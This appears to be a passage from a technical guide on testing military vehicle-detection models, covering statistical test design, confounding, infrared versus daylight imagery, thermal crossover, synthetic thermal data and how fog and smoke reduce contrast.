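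Testers should label conditions without looking at the model's output. If an annotator marks an image as "heavily obscured" after seeing that the model missed the vehicle, recall for that condition will be low whatever caused the miss. Labels taken from flight logs, camera settings and weather records avoid this problem. For conditions that require judgement, such as how much of a vehicle is hidden, two annotators can label the same images separately and compare their labels.

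Annotators also need to draw the true boxes without seeing the model's output. Suppose a slice has 100 targets and the model finds 70. If annotators start from the model's boxes and notice only 10 of the 30 missed targets, the measured recall is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, instead of 70%. This error will be largest in fog or darkness, where people also struggle to see the targets. CDAO's slides suggest using a model's test results to find possible labelling errors. This can be useful, but if reviewers recheck only the labels that differ from the model's output, most of their corrections will raise its score.

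### Holding out whole clips

Successive video frames are nearly identical. If a tester randomly assigns 70% of the frames to training and 30% to testing, almost every test frame will closely resemble a training frame, and the score will partly measure memorization. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are also near-duplicates, so Shaya avoided new random splits. The standard *ATRNet-STAR* split is random, so its 96.4% score may be somewhat inflated.

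Testers can avoid this problem by assigning whole clips to either training or testing. If one flight produced several clips of the same vehicles, they should all go in the same set. The Department of Defense manual requires that the independent test set have "no common instance" with the other sets, but a tester could satisfy that wording while splitting neighbouring frames between sets, since they are technically different images. An even stricter approach is to hold out every clip from one sensor or platform for testing.

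File metadata can also reveal the answer, so a model given a clip's location may not need the image of the vehicle. Wise and colleagues removed information about the target from the image headers and warned users not to exploit the recorded site, time or coordinates.

### How certain a slice's score is

Suppose a slice has 20 independent targets and the model finds 18, a recall of 90%. The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range of 77% to 103%, even though recall cannot exceed 100%. If the model had found all 20, the same method would give an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

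The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true recall for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that true recall and not from the observed one. With observed recall *p*, *n* independent targets and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

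If a model detects 18 of 20 targets in one condition, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate is 70% to 97%. If it detects all 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. Even with no misses, a condition needs at least 35 independent targets before the lower limit passes 90%.

Frames from one clip are not independent, so the number of frames overstates how much a tester knows. If the model finds a tank in one frame, it will probably find it in the next. The within-clip correlation measures this on a scale from 0, where frames are independent, to 1, where the model finds the target either in every frame of a clip or in none. With *m* frames per clip and correlation ρ, the design effect is

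1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

If a test set has 1,000 frames from 20 clips of 50 frames each, with one target per frame and a within-clip correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. At 90% recall, the Wilson interval is about 77% to 96% for this effective sample, compared with 88% to 92% for 1,000 independent targets.

Lengthening each clip to 500 frames expands the test set to 10,000 frames but raises the effective sample only from 39 to 40. Keeping the total at 1,000 frames but drawing five from each of 200 clips raises it to 333. A tester with a fixed annotation budget should therefore label a few frames from many clips.

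Resampling by clip gives an interval without an estimate of the correlation. A program draws 20 clips at random from the 20 available, returning each clip before the next draw, so some clips can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates recall on the drawn clips, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method also works for average precision and false-alarm rates, for which the Wilson formula is unsuitable. To compare two models, the program should score both on the same drawn clips and record the difference.

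*Beyond Benchmarks* tested a general-purpose image model on 289 cropped pictures of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model named the vehicle type correctly in 81%, 45% and 88% of the pictures from the three videos, or about 78% overall. Treating the pictures as independent gives a confidence interval of 73% to 82%. Resampling whole videos instead gives 45% to 88%, because one draw in 27 picks the worst video all three times. Three videos are too few for any method to give a trustworthy interval, but the wider one reflects much more accurately how little this test can predict about a fourth video.

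### Pass marks and sample sizes

Testers should set a pass mark for each slice before they see any results, because a team that has already seen 74% recall in snow can persuade itself that 70% is enough. The marks can differ between slices, since detection is harder in dense fog than in sunshine. Each slice also needs a limit on false alarms.

A cautious rule is that a slice passes only if its whole interval lies above the mark and fails only if its whole interval lies below. For example:

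| Slice | Effective sample | Recall | 95% interval | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, no snow | 200 | 95% | 91–97% | 90% | Pass |
| Infrared, no snow | 150 | 88% | 82–92% | 80% | Pass |
| Daylight, snow | 39 | 90% | 77–96% | 80% | Undecided |
| Infrared, snow | 60 | 60% | 47–71% | 80% | Fail |

Infrared images without snow pass. Daylight images with snow have higher recall but don't pass, because the sample is too small, so the tester needs more snow clips before deciding. The report should put the result for the worst slice, infrared with snow, beside the headline score and give its sample size, because 60% on an effective sample of 60 is a much more serious finding than 60% on five targets.

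How many targets a slice needs depends on the difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose recall is 90% in one slice and 80% in another. The tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the real one (the power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard approximation:

targets per slice = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196.

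So each slice needs about 200 independent targets. Telling 90% from 85% takes nearly 700. If the clips are like those in the earlier example, with a design effect of 25.5, each slice needs 5,100 frames from 102 clips to match 200 independent targets. Few public military datasets have close to that many.

### False warnings when there are many slices

Testing many slices produces false warnings by chance. If a model is equally good in 20 independent slices and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The figure is somewhat different when slices share clips, but the problem remains.

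The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of slices. Testing each of the 20 slices at the 0.25% level keeps the overall chance of a false warning below 5%, but telling 90% from 80% then takes about 370 targets per slice instead of about 200. The alternative is to treat a warning as provisional and retest that slice on new clips. A real weakness will usually show up again, while a slice without one has only a 5% chance of failing the retest. Retesting seems better when new footage is cheap, because a strict correction makes it easier to miss a real weakness.

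The worst of many slices also tends to look worse than it is. If true recall is 90% in all 20 slices and each has 100 independent targets, the lowest measured recall will typically be around 84%. Testing on new clips corrects this as well, since bad luck in the original sample doesn't carry over.

### Separating one condition from another

Confounding occurs when two conditions change together, so a tester can't tell which one affected the result. Suppose a model has 90% recall on day clips, all from drone A, and 60% on night clips, all from drone B. The 30-point gap could come from darkness, drone B's camera or both, and more clips of the same kind would not help the tester determine which.

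Some overlap between the conditions makes the problem solvable. In this example every clip has the same number of targets:

| | Day clips | Day recall | Night clips | Night recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90 | 90% | 10 | 80% |
| Drone B | 10 | 70% | 90 | 60% |
| Both | 100 | 88% | 100 | 62% |

Recall falls by 10 points at night for each drone. The overall drop is 26 points, and the other 16 arise because drone B, which did most of the night flying, has recall 20 points lower than drone A's at any hour.

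Regression makes this separation for many conditions at once. In its simplest form the analyst fits the equation

recall = *a* + *b* × night + *c* × drone B,

where "night" and "drone B" are 1 if they apply and 0 if not. For the table above, *a* is 90%, *b* is −10 points and *c* is −20 points. In practice analysts usually fit the logarithm of the odds of detection, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, and they have to allow for the correlation within clips. If darkness harms drone B more than drone A, the equation also needs a term for the combination. Regression can't help when every night clip comes from drone B and every day clip from drone A, because "night" and "drone B" are then the same column of numbers. Even in the table, the estimates depend heavily on the two groups of 10 clips.

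A crossed design prevents the problem during filming. Each drone flies both by day and by night, ideally with 50 clips in each of the four groups. Average recall is then 80% by day and 70% by night, so the 10-point effect is visible without any adjustment.

Matched pairs go further by keeping almost everything except the tested condition the same. A drone might film a parked vehicle at noon and again at midnight, from the same height and direction. Suppose testers collect 200 such pairs, each at a different place. The model finds the vehicle both times in 150 pairs and neither time in 14. In 30 pairs it finds the vehicle only by day, and in 6 only by night. Recall is therefore 90% by day and 78% by night. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, uses only the 36 pairs in which the day and night results differ. It squares the difference between 30 and 6 and divides by their sum,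 which gives 576 / 36 = 16. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Simulated effects produce matched pairs automatically, since the original and altered images show the same scene. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a model that recognised dog breeds with 90% accuracy fell to 38% when the researchers gave each test image one of five simulated effects, such as snow or motion blur, at one of four strengths. The 38% figure combines all the effects and strengths, so it doesn't show which effects caused the drop. The mixture suited the researchers' purpose of testing a method for grouping errors. A tester who wanted to measure each effect could apply all 20 combinations of effect and strength to each of the 887 test images, which would give 17,740 images without any new photographs.

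MSTAR confounds test conditions with each other and vehicle types with the ground around them. The public data have no articulated vehicles at depression angles of 15 to 17 degrees, so comparing open hatches at a steeper angle with closed hatches at 15 degrees would mix the effect of the hatch with that of the angle. To test the influence of the background, Shaya blanked out the center of every image, including the vehicle. A network trained on the remaining 16-pixel border still classified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

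### Covering combinations of conditions

A fully crossed design soon becomes too large. Suppose a tester uses two sensors, four levels of visibility, five terrains, three states of the target (intact, damaged and destroyed), three levels of footage quality and four platforms. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. With 200 independent targets for each combination, the test would need 288,000 targets.

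Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense manual names among its methods, reduces the number of tests needed. Its most common form, pairwise coverage, pairs every level of each factor with every level of every other factor in at least one test. The six factors have 181 such pairs of levels, and one test covers 15 of them. At least 20 tests are needed, because the five terrains and four levels of visibility form 20 pairs and each test can include only one. Software can search for a set of tests that is close to this minimum and leaves out impossible combinations.

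Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. A burnt-out tank that has cooled to the temperature of the surrounding snow may be nearly invisible in infrared. The model might still detect burnt-out tanks in infrared on warm sand, burnt-out tanks in snow by daylight, and intact tanks in snow in infrared. Those three tests cover every pair of these conditions but miss the failure. Sensor, terrain and target state have 30 three-way combinations, so a set of 20 tests omits at least 10. Covering every three-way combination of the six factors takes at least 80 tests, because terrain, visibility and platform alone have 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations.

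A pair that appears in only one test also gets little data. With ten independent clips in each of 20 tests, a particular terrain might appear in 40 clips, but only ten of those would also have a particular level of visibility. If the model fails on those ten, the tester can't tell whether the pair or one of the other four conditions in the test caused the failure. Pairwise coverage therefore works best as a search for failures, followed by matched pairs wherever the model does poorly. Testers can also add specific three-way combinations that soldiers expect to meet, such as destroyed vehicles in snow seen by infrared, without testing the other 1,400.

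## Infrared against daylight imagery

A daylight camera and a thermal camera can produce very different images of the same tank at the same moment. The daylight image shows paint, shadows and the outline of the turret, while the thermal image might show a bright engine deck and warm tracks on a dim hull. A model trained only on daylight images may not find the tank in the thermal one. But "infrared" covers several kinds of camera, and some produce images much closer to daylight images than to thermal ones.

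### Reflected light and emitted heat

Daylight cameras record light that the scene reflects. Thermal cameras record radiation that objects emit because they are warm, so they work in complete darkness. The hotter an object is, the shorter the wavelength at which it emits most strongly:

peak wavelength (micrometres) = 2,898 / temperature (kelvin).

*All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) explains that a hull at 27 °C (300 K) emits most strongly at about 9.7 micrometres (µm), in the long-wave band. An exhaust at 527 °C (800 K) peaks at about 3.6 µm, in the mid-wave band. The infrared band limits below follow *Smoothness-based Edge Detection using Low-SNR Camera for Robot Navigation* (2017), though many authors extend the long-wave band to 14 µm.

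| Band | Wavelength | Main signal | What a detector gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.4–0.7 µm | Reflected light | Colour, texture and shadow, but little in the dark |
| Near infrared | 0.7–1.0 µm | Reflected light | Keeps texture and sharp edges, loses colour; plants look bright |
| Short-wave | 1.0–3.0 µm | Mostly reflected light | Loses colour; paint and cloth can change brightness; very hot parts glow |
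| Mid-wave | 3.0–5.0 µm | Emitted heat, plus sunlight by day | Hot engines and exhausts stand out; painted markings fade |
| Long-wave | 8.0–12.0 µm | Emitted heat | Whole vehicles and people stand out if their temperature differs from the ground's; colour and most fine texture disappear |

A thermal camera measures apparent temperature, which depends on an object's surface as well as its actual temperature. Bare metal emits weakly and reflects its surroundings, so a shiny panel can look as cold as the sky above it. The camera's software then spreads the temperatures in the frame over a set of grey levels, usually 256. If the frame runs from 10 to 30 °C, a vehicle 2 °C warmer than the ground differs from it by about 26 levels. If a fire enters the frame and the software extends the scale to 266 °C, the same vehicle differs from the ground by only two levels. Many cameras reduce this effect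 by ignoring the most extreme values.

Near-infrared cameras and night-vision goggles need some light, from the moon, the stars or a lamp. As the light fades, a camera either amplifies its signal, which amplifies the noise too, or lengthens the exposure, which blurs anything that moves. A detector can therefore lose faint edges long before the scene is dark. Testers can define low-light slices by light-meter readings, which are more precise than labels such as "dusk".

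### Near and long-wave infrared in a test with people

*Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) shows how much detection range can differ between two infrared bands. Eleven people looked for radio towers and similar structures in 150 images from Florida, some in near infrared and some in long-wave. The researchers shrank the near-infrared images to roughly the resolution of the long-wave ones. They fitted a US Army model of human vision to the results and estimated that observers would detect half the towers of a given size at 3.38 km in near infrared and at 1.37 km in long-wave.

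Humid air probably explains much of the difference. The fitted transmission was 75% per kilometre in near infrared and 23% in long-wave, so over 3 km about 42% of the near-infrared signal would get through and about 1% of the long-wave. The researchers consider the long-wave figure unusually low and attribute it mainly to water vapour. In a dry desert the gap might be much smaller. Near infrared also showed more lampposts and trees that people could confuse with towers. Without lights on the towers, near infrared would work only by day.

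The paper also suggests that a detection model can find towers better than people can in long-wave images beyond about 1.1 km. The evidence is weak because it compares the model's average confidence with the share of towers that people found, and a model can be confident but wrong. The comparison also covers only towers against clear sky. In a test on image sequences with more varied backgrounds, the same model missed 49 of 157 towers.

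### Thermal crossover

Thermal crossover occurs when a target and its background reach the same apparent temperature, which makes the target hard to see in infrared imagery. Suppose a parked car with a cold engine is 8 °C warmer than the soil at 3 p.m. Its thin metal cools faster than the soil, and by 9 p.m. the car is 3 °C colder. If the difference changes steadily, it reaches zero at about 7:20 p.m. The car is hard to see for some time before and after that, then reappears as a dark shape on brighter ground. The reverse happens in the morning, when the car warms faster than the soil.

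Thermal crossover typically happens twice a day, according to Gallagher and Oughton's *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022). They expect it to be worse for drones, because a camera on the ground often sees the target against a cold horizon, while a drone looks down at warm earth. But Zhao, Ji and colleagues warn in *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor* (2016) that crossover can happen at any time of day. Cloud, wind, rain and the type of ground all shift it, so testers can't predict it from the time of day alone.

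The relative brightness of two backgrounds can also reverse. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) includes two thermal images of the same place on the North Carolina coast, taken at different times of day. Land is brighter than water in one and darker in the other. A model that learned to associate vehicles with the brighter surface could start looking for them on the water.

*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports that drone flights detected people best in the morning, when they found 77%, 81% and 100% of those present. The researchers made too few flights to draw firm conclusions, but the pattern is consistent with physics, because the ground can be close to body temperature for several hours after noon, which makes people harder to distinguish in thermal images.

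A score for the whole night can hide thermal crossover. If vehicles appear evenly through a ten-hour night, a model that finds 90% of them during nine hours and 20% during the remaining hour still has a recall of 83% for the night.

### White-hot and black-hot display

Most thermal cameras let the user choose between white-hot display, where warm objects are bright, and black-hot display, where they are dark. With 256 grey levels, switching between them replaces each value *v* with 255 − *v*. If a tank has a value of 200 and the ground 90, switching gives 55 for the tank and 165 for the ground. The difference is 110 either way, but a model that has learned to detect bright vehicles on dark ground may miss the tank when it is darker than the ground.

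Polarity is therefore one of the easiest conditions to test. The tester inverts every thermal image and runs the model again, which gives pairs of images that differ only in polarity. Unlike simulated fog, the inversion reproduces the real effect exactly, as long as the tester leaves any on-screen text unchanged. Some thermal footage uses false colours instead, and the tester can apply those palettes in the same way.

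Inverting thermal images can't replace filming after crossover. Inverting a white-hot image of a warm tank makes the engine the darkest part of the tank, but in a real white-hot image of a cold tank that has just started up, the hull is dark and the engine is bright. A model could handle the inverted image and still fail on the real one.

Developers can also train on inverted images. *Unsupervised Image-generation Enhanced Adaptation for Object Detection in Thermal images* (2020) found that thermal images generated from visible ones showed people with the opposite brightness to real thermal images. The researchers added inverted copies to make the training data more varied.

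### Why infrared and night need separate tests

Datasets often pair daylight cameras with day and thermal cameras with night. Suppose a model that learned from both kinds of image has these recalls:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | 92% | 30% |
| Long-wave camera | 75% | 88% |

Switching from the visible camera to the long-wave infrared camera lowers the model's score by 17 points by day and raises it by 58 points at night. A test set with only visible images by day and only long-wave images at night would give scores of 92% and 88%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that infrared lowers the score by 4 points.

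To compare infrared with daylight imagery, testers should mount both cameras side by side and film the same targets at every time of day, so that each moment gives a matched visible and infrared pair. They should record the hours since sunset or sunrise, not just "day" or "night", and if possible measure the temperature difference between target and ground. That difference is more directly relevant than the time, because it can vary widely between two vehicles filmed at the same hour.

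Engine state needs its own clips. A vehicle that has stood unused overnight, one that has idled for half an hour and one that has just driven 20 km can look like three different objects in a thermal image. Driving also warms the tracks or tyres. If every warm vehicle in the test is moving and every cold one is parked, the tester can't separate heat from movement, so the set should include parked vehicles with warm engines. (Burnt-out vehicles are a separate case, since damage changes their shape as well as their heat.)

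Four times of day (day, dusk, night and dawn) and two engine states make eight groups of clips to film. Both cameras record each clip, and software produces the second infrared polarity, giving eight visible slices and 16 infrared ones. At 200 independent targets per group, the test needs 1,600 filmed targets. That is a lot of work, but filming all 24 slices separately would take 4,800.

If annotators draw the ground-truth boxes using only thermal images, they will miss vehicles that have blended into the ground, and measured recall during thermal crossover will be too high. They can use the visible image by day, but at night neither image may show the vehicle. A GPS tracker on each test vehicle would solve this problem. The two cameras are also in slightly different positions, so annotators need to check any box they copy from one image to the other.

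*Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking* (2025) is a small example of a crossed design. It tested each of 11 blends of visible and long-wave infrared images in full light, dim light and darkness. Blends weighted towards the visible image worked best in full and dim light, and more even blends worked best in darkness. However, the targets were coloured mugs, and the study compared the blends by average confidence instead of recall or precision.

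### Two comparisons from 2022

Gallagher and Oughton trained separate YOLOv7 models on visible images, long-wave images and an even blend of the two, filmed from a bicycle and from drones. The targets were cars, trucks and people. These were the best mAP@0.5 scores for each type:

| Images | From the ground | From the air |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Long-wave | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Blend | 98.4% | 86.9% |

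Every test image was taken in daytime, and the paper warns that the scores don't fully indicate how the models would perform in the real world. In some frames of new video shot above a motorway at noon, the long-wave model detected only about half as many cars as the visible model. In footage from just after sunset, the long-wave model found about a third of all the cars, despite scoring 90.9% on the test images, and the visible model found very few. The paper suggests that the long-wave model's misses were due to thermal crossover, in which cars and warm asphalt look similar in infrared. Low thermal resolution may also have contributed at noon.

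When the drone turned to see the cars from the side, the blend made almost five times as many detections as the long-wave model, but the counts included false alarms. On a cold morning over a car park, the long-wave model mostly found vehicles whose sides faced the sun. The direction of the sunlight therefore affected which cars it found, even with the same camera, air temperature and time.

These video results suggest why the daytime score was misleading, but they don't show how much each cause contributed, because the noon and sunset flights differed in height and air temperature as well as in light. The models were standard for 2022, and several generations of detectors have appeared since.

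*WiSARD* (Broyles, Hayner and Leung, 2022) presents a dataset of drone images of people in the wilderness of Washington State, made for search and rescue. The researchers trained one YOLOv5 model on visible images and another on long-wave infrared (thermal) images. The visible model had 84.5% recall and 94.4% precision, and the thermal model had 95.9% recall and 97.6% precision. These scores aren't directly comparable because the two models were tested on different images. The researchers cut the visible images into tiles and removed nearly all tiles without a person, which left few empty areas where the visible model could raise a false alarm. They left the thermal images whole. About 19% of the dataset's thermal images were also taken at night, compared with 5% of the visible ones.

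In one example, people stand on a rocky shore whose apparent temperature almost matches that of their bodies. The thermal model misses all of them, while the visible model finds a person with high confidence. In another example, at dusk, the visible model misses two people whom the thermal model finds.

### Why separate scores don't measure transfer

A developer with plenty of daylight footage may want to know whether a model trained on it will work on a thermal camera. That requires training on one kind of image and testing on the other. The WiSARD scores, here as mAP@0.5, fill only two of the four cells:

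| | Tested on visible | Tested on thermal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on visible | 89.2% | Not measured |
| Trained on thermal | Not measured | 97.7% |

The visible model could score 80% or close to zero on thermal images without changing either reported figure. Gallagher and Oughton's scores have the same gap. A full test would use the same scenes to fill all four cells and add a third row for a model trained on both types of image. The drop along the first row would show how much accuracy is lost when the camera changes, and the third row would show how much of that loss mixed training recovers.

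For military vehicles, the most useful public source is the US Army database used to test *YOLOatr*. The Army filmed it in 2006, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). It contains visible and mid-wave infrared videos of vehicles such as T-72s and BMP-2s at distances of 1 to 5 km. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), it also includes weather data and target temperature differences. Testers could therefore break down results by temperature as well as time of day.

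*Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists 189 mid-wave videos and 97 visible ones, each 1,800 frames long. *FDCT* (2025) gives matching frame totals, but with the two bands swapped. The 2023 count seems more likely, because a mid-wave camera can also film at night. If it is correct, comparing all the mid-wave videos with all the visible ones would mix the effect of the sensor with that of darkness.

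*Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation* (2024) uses this database to study transfer from mid-wave infrared to visible images. But the researchers started with cropped images of vehicles, which they rescaled as if every vehicle were 2 km away. The study can show whether a program identifies a vehicle correctly after something else has found it, but not whether a detector would find it in the full frame.

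### The KIIT-MiTA images and false thermal data

KIIT-MiTA is a set of 1,700 drone images with seven classes of military target, including tanks, artillery and soldiers. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* made four new versions of it: greyscale, "thermal", "night vision" and one with light fog and blur. None of them involved an infrared camera. For the thermal version, the researchers converted each visible image to greyscale, stretched its contrast and coloured it with Inferno, a standard palette that runs from black through purple and orange to pale yellow. For night vision, they brightened the greyscale image and tinted it green.

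The scores come from four separately trained YOLOv11s models, one for each version:

| Version | mAP@0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 60.3% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| "Thermal" | 68.0% | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| "Night vision" | 70.1% | 71.3% | 66.2% |
| Light fog and blur | 69.4% | 62.4% | 55.5% |

In one passage, the paper lists night vision and greyscale as the versions with the highest mAP, but greyscale has the lowest mAP in the paper's table. Greyscale does have the highest recall, so the ranking depends on the metric used.

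Recolouring adds no information about temperature, because the palette assigns one fixed colour to each grey level. An engine cover at 90 °C and a cold rock get the same colour if they reflect equal amounts of light. The colours can even be the reverse of those in a real thermal image. A white van that has stood in the cold all night turns yellow, as if it were hot, because white paint reflects a lot of light, while a dark green tank with its engine running turns purple.

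The recoloured images therefore contain no information that the greyscale images lack, so the gap between 60.3% and 68.0% can't come from heat. It may come from the contrast stretch, from starting weights that suit coloured images better, or from chance differences between training runs. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. It also gives no score for the original colour images, so it is unclear whether any version made detection harder.

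The recoloured images could still be used to test how much a model depends on colour, by running it on the original images and then on all four versions. But it would be wrong to call the result "thermal performance".

### Translating visible images into infrared

RGB-to-infrared translation uses a program trained on matched pairs of ordinary colour (red, green and blue) and infrared images. The program learns how roads, trees and vehicles usually look in infrared, then predicts an infrared version of a new colour image. It can reproduce thermal patterns that a palette can't, but it still can't determine whether a particular engine is running.

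*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether infrared images translated from visible ones help to train detectors. The team, from the Dutch organisation TNO, used five civilian drone datasets with matched visible and long-wave infrared images. Three of them, with 24,704 pairs in total, trained both the translators and a baseline detector, RF-DETR. The other two, Kust4K and VTUAV, were not used to train the translators. Kust4K has views similar to the training data, but VTUAV comes from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, while most of the training images come from 80 metres or higher.

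The baseline detector learned only from real infrared images in the first three datasets. The team then added training images from each new dataset in different forms and always tested on real infrared images. The scores are mAP@0.5:0.95, averaged over three training runs:

| Images added to the training data | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Visible | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| Greyscale | 59.3% | 33.7% |
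| Translated | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| Translated, three random versions | 60.1% | 38.4% |
| Translated, in the styles of the three training datasets | 59.3% | 40.6% |
| Greyscale and translated | 62.4% | 40.2% |
| Real infrared | 67.5% | 52.3% |

The translations in the table come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with an add-on called ControlNet that keeps the layout of the visible image. They produce large gains over the baseline, but much of each gain is unrelated to heat. Training on greyscale images alone, which lets the detector learn the new roads, viewing angles and vehicle sizes, closes about half of the gap between the baseline and real infrared on Kust4K, and 30% on VTUAV. A single translation adds 3.6 points to the greyscale result on VTUAV but only 0.7 on Kust4K, which is no more than the variation between training runs.

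FLUX.2, an image-editing model the team had adapted to the task, was the only translation method that lowered the score, by 4.5 points on both datasets. It sometimes moved the vehicles, so the bounding boxes from the visible images no longer fitted them.

Even the baseline was trained on infrared images, so the study doesn't measure how a detector trained only on visible light performs on infrared. The baseline's drop from 63.3% on familiar datasets to 25.6% on VTUAV reflects a change of place, height and camera. The results are also weak evidence of performance on difficult nights, because the alignment program rejected many pairs whose visible image was too dark to match, and annotators masked areas they couldn't label reliably. All five datasets use long-wave infrared, so mid-wave cameras need a separate test.

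A force with visible footage of a new region but no thermal footage should try training its detector on greyscale and translated images together. Detectors trained on real infrared still scored 5 points higher on Kust4K and at least 10 points higher on VTUAV than those trained on any substitute, so even a short filming campaign may be worth the cost. The test set should always consist of real infrared images. If the translation model also produced the test images, a detector could score well by learning the artifacts that model introduces.

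### Paired video in RAVEN-Bench

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 video question-answering models on *RAVEN-Bench*, which has 100 matched pairs of visible and infrared video from an aircraft and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered the same questions using the visible video, the infrared video or both, which makes the effect of the input easy to isolate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring model when given both videos, got 46.2% with visible video, 44.9% with infrared and 49.6% with both. Guessing would give 25%, and people scored 82.3% on a subset of the questions.

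The benchmark's controls would also help test whether a detector that combines two cameras uses both or mostly ignores one. In one set of tests, the correct pairs raised the score by 3.1 points over the better single video. Showing the same video twice raised it by less than 1 point, and mismatched pairs lowered it. The gain therefore came mainly from having two matching views, not just more frames.

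RAVEN-Bench doesn't test detection. It has no ground-truth bounding boxes and doesn't measure recall or false alarms. A model can answer a question about a truck without being able to locate it. All the footage comes from one aircraft and one camera system in western North America, and Hu and colleagues say that the groups of clips for each weather condition, height and viewing angle are too small to compare. Testers with access to the videos could add boxes to make them suitable for matched detection tests.

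## Fog, smoke, distance and partial cover

A slice labelled "poor visibility" usually mixes three causes of missed targets. Fog or smoke lowers the contrast between a target and its surroundings, distance leaves fewer pixels on the target, and vegetation or buildings hide part of it. Each cause needs its own test because the remedies differ. A longer lens, for example, puts more pixels on a distant tank but doesn't restore the contrast lost to fog.

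### How fog reduces contrast

Fog droplets scatter some of the target's light away from the lens. They also scatter daylight from the surroundings into the lens, which adds a grey veil called airlight. For each pixel, the camera records

recorded brightness = *t* × true brightness + (1 − *t*) × airlight,

where the transmission *t* is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a tank has a brightness of 60, the field behind it 160 and the airlight 200. With a transmission of 14%, the camera records about 180 for the tank and 194 for the field. The airlight is the same in both, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, and the original difference of 100 shrinks to 14.

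Every metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so contrast falls exponentially with range *R*:

contrast at range *R* = initial contrast × exp(−β*R*).

The extinction coefficient β is larger in denser fog. The formula is exact for a target against the horizon sky. Against darker ground, relative contrast falls somewhat further than the formula gives, because the airlight also brightens the background.

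Visibility *V* is a more familiar measure than β. The World Meteorological Organization, or WMO, defines it as the greatest distance at which a person can see and recognise a black object of suitable size against the horizon sky. If people need 2% contrast to do that, *V* = 3.912/β, because exp(−3.912) = 0.02. The share of contrast left at each range is then:

| Range | Visibility 5 km | Visibility 2 km | Visibility 500 m |
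|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 86% | 68% | 21% |
| 500 m | 68% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 km | 46% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 2 km | 21% | 2% | Practically none |

The same fog can therefore make detection easy at one range and impossible at another. In 2 km visibility, vehicles 200 m away keep most of their contrast, while vehicles 2 km away keep almost none. At 1 km in 500 m visibility, a difference of 100 grey levels between target and background shrinks to 0.04 of a level. An ordinary 8-bit image can't record a difference that small, so no detection model could find the target in it.

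Testers should also check which threshold a visibility figure uses. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international body for marine aids to navigation, gives 5% as the agreed value for practical observations and 2% for ideal conditions. Sensors at British weather stations report the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. With a 5% threshold, the factor is about 3.0 instead of 3.912, so a reported visibility of 2 km leaves 22% of the contrast at 1 km instead of 14%.

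For a drone, the contrast lost to fog depends on the length of the path through the fog, which can be much shorter than the range to the target. Suppose fog with a visibility of 500 m forms a layer 50 m deep and the drone flies above it. When the camera points 45 degrees below the horizontal, its line of sight passes through 71 m of fog and 58% of the contrast remains. At 5 degrees, the path is 574 m and only about 1% remains. A test that records visibility but not camera angle would put both images in the same slice.

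### Why smoke affects each camera differently

The extinction coefficient depends on wavelength. Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter little of the light. Most particles in wood smoke are smaller than 1 µm, so a cloud that hides a vehicle from a daylight camera may hardly affect a long-wave infrared camera working at around 10 µm. For example, if β*R* through the cloud is 4 in visible light and 0.4 in long-wave infrared, 2% of the contrast remains in the visible image and 67% in the thermal one. Fog droplets are often 10 µm across or larger, so dense fog can block both cameras.

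Armies also make smoke specifically to block infrared. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army smoke generator that can release fog oil against visible-light cameras, graphite against infrared cameras and carbon fibre against radar. A good result for a thermal camera in fog-oil smoke is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in graphite smoke. The test report should state the smoke material, the camera's band and the transmission measured in that band.

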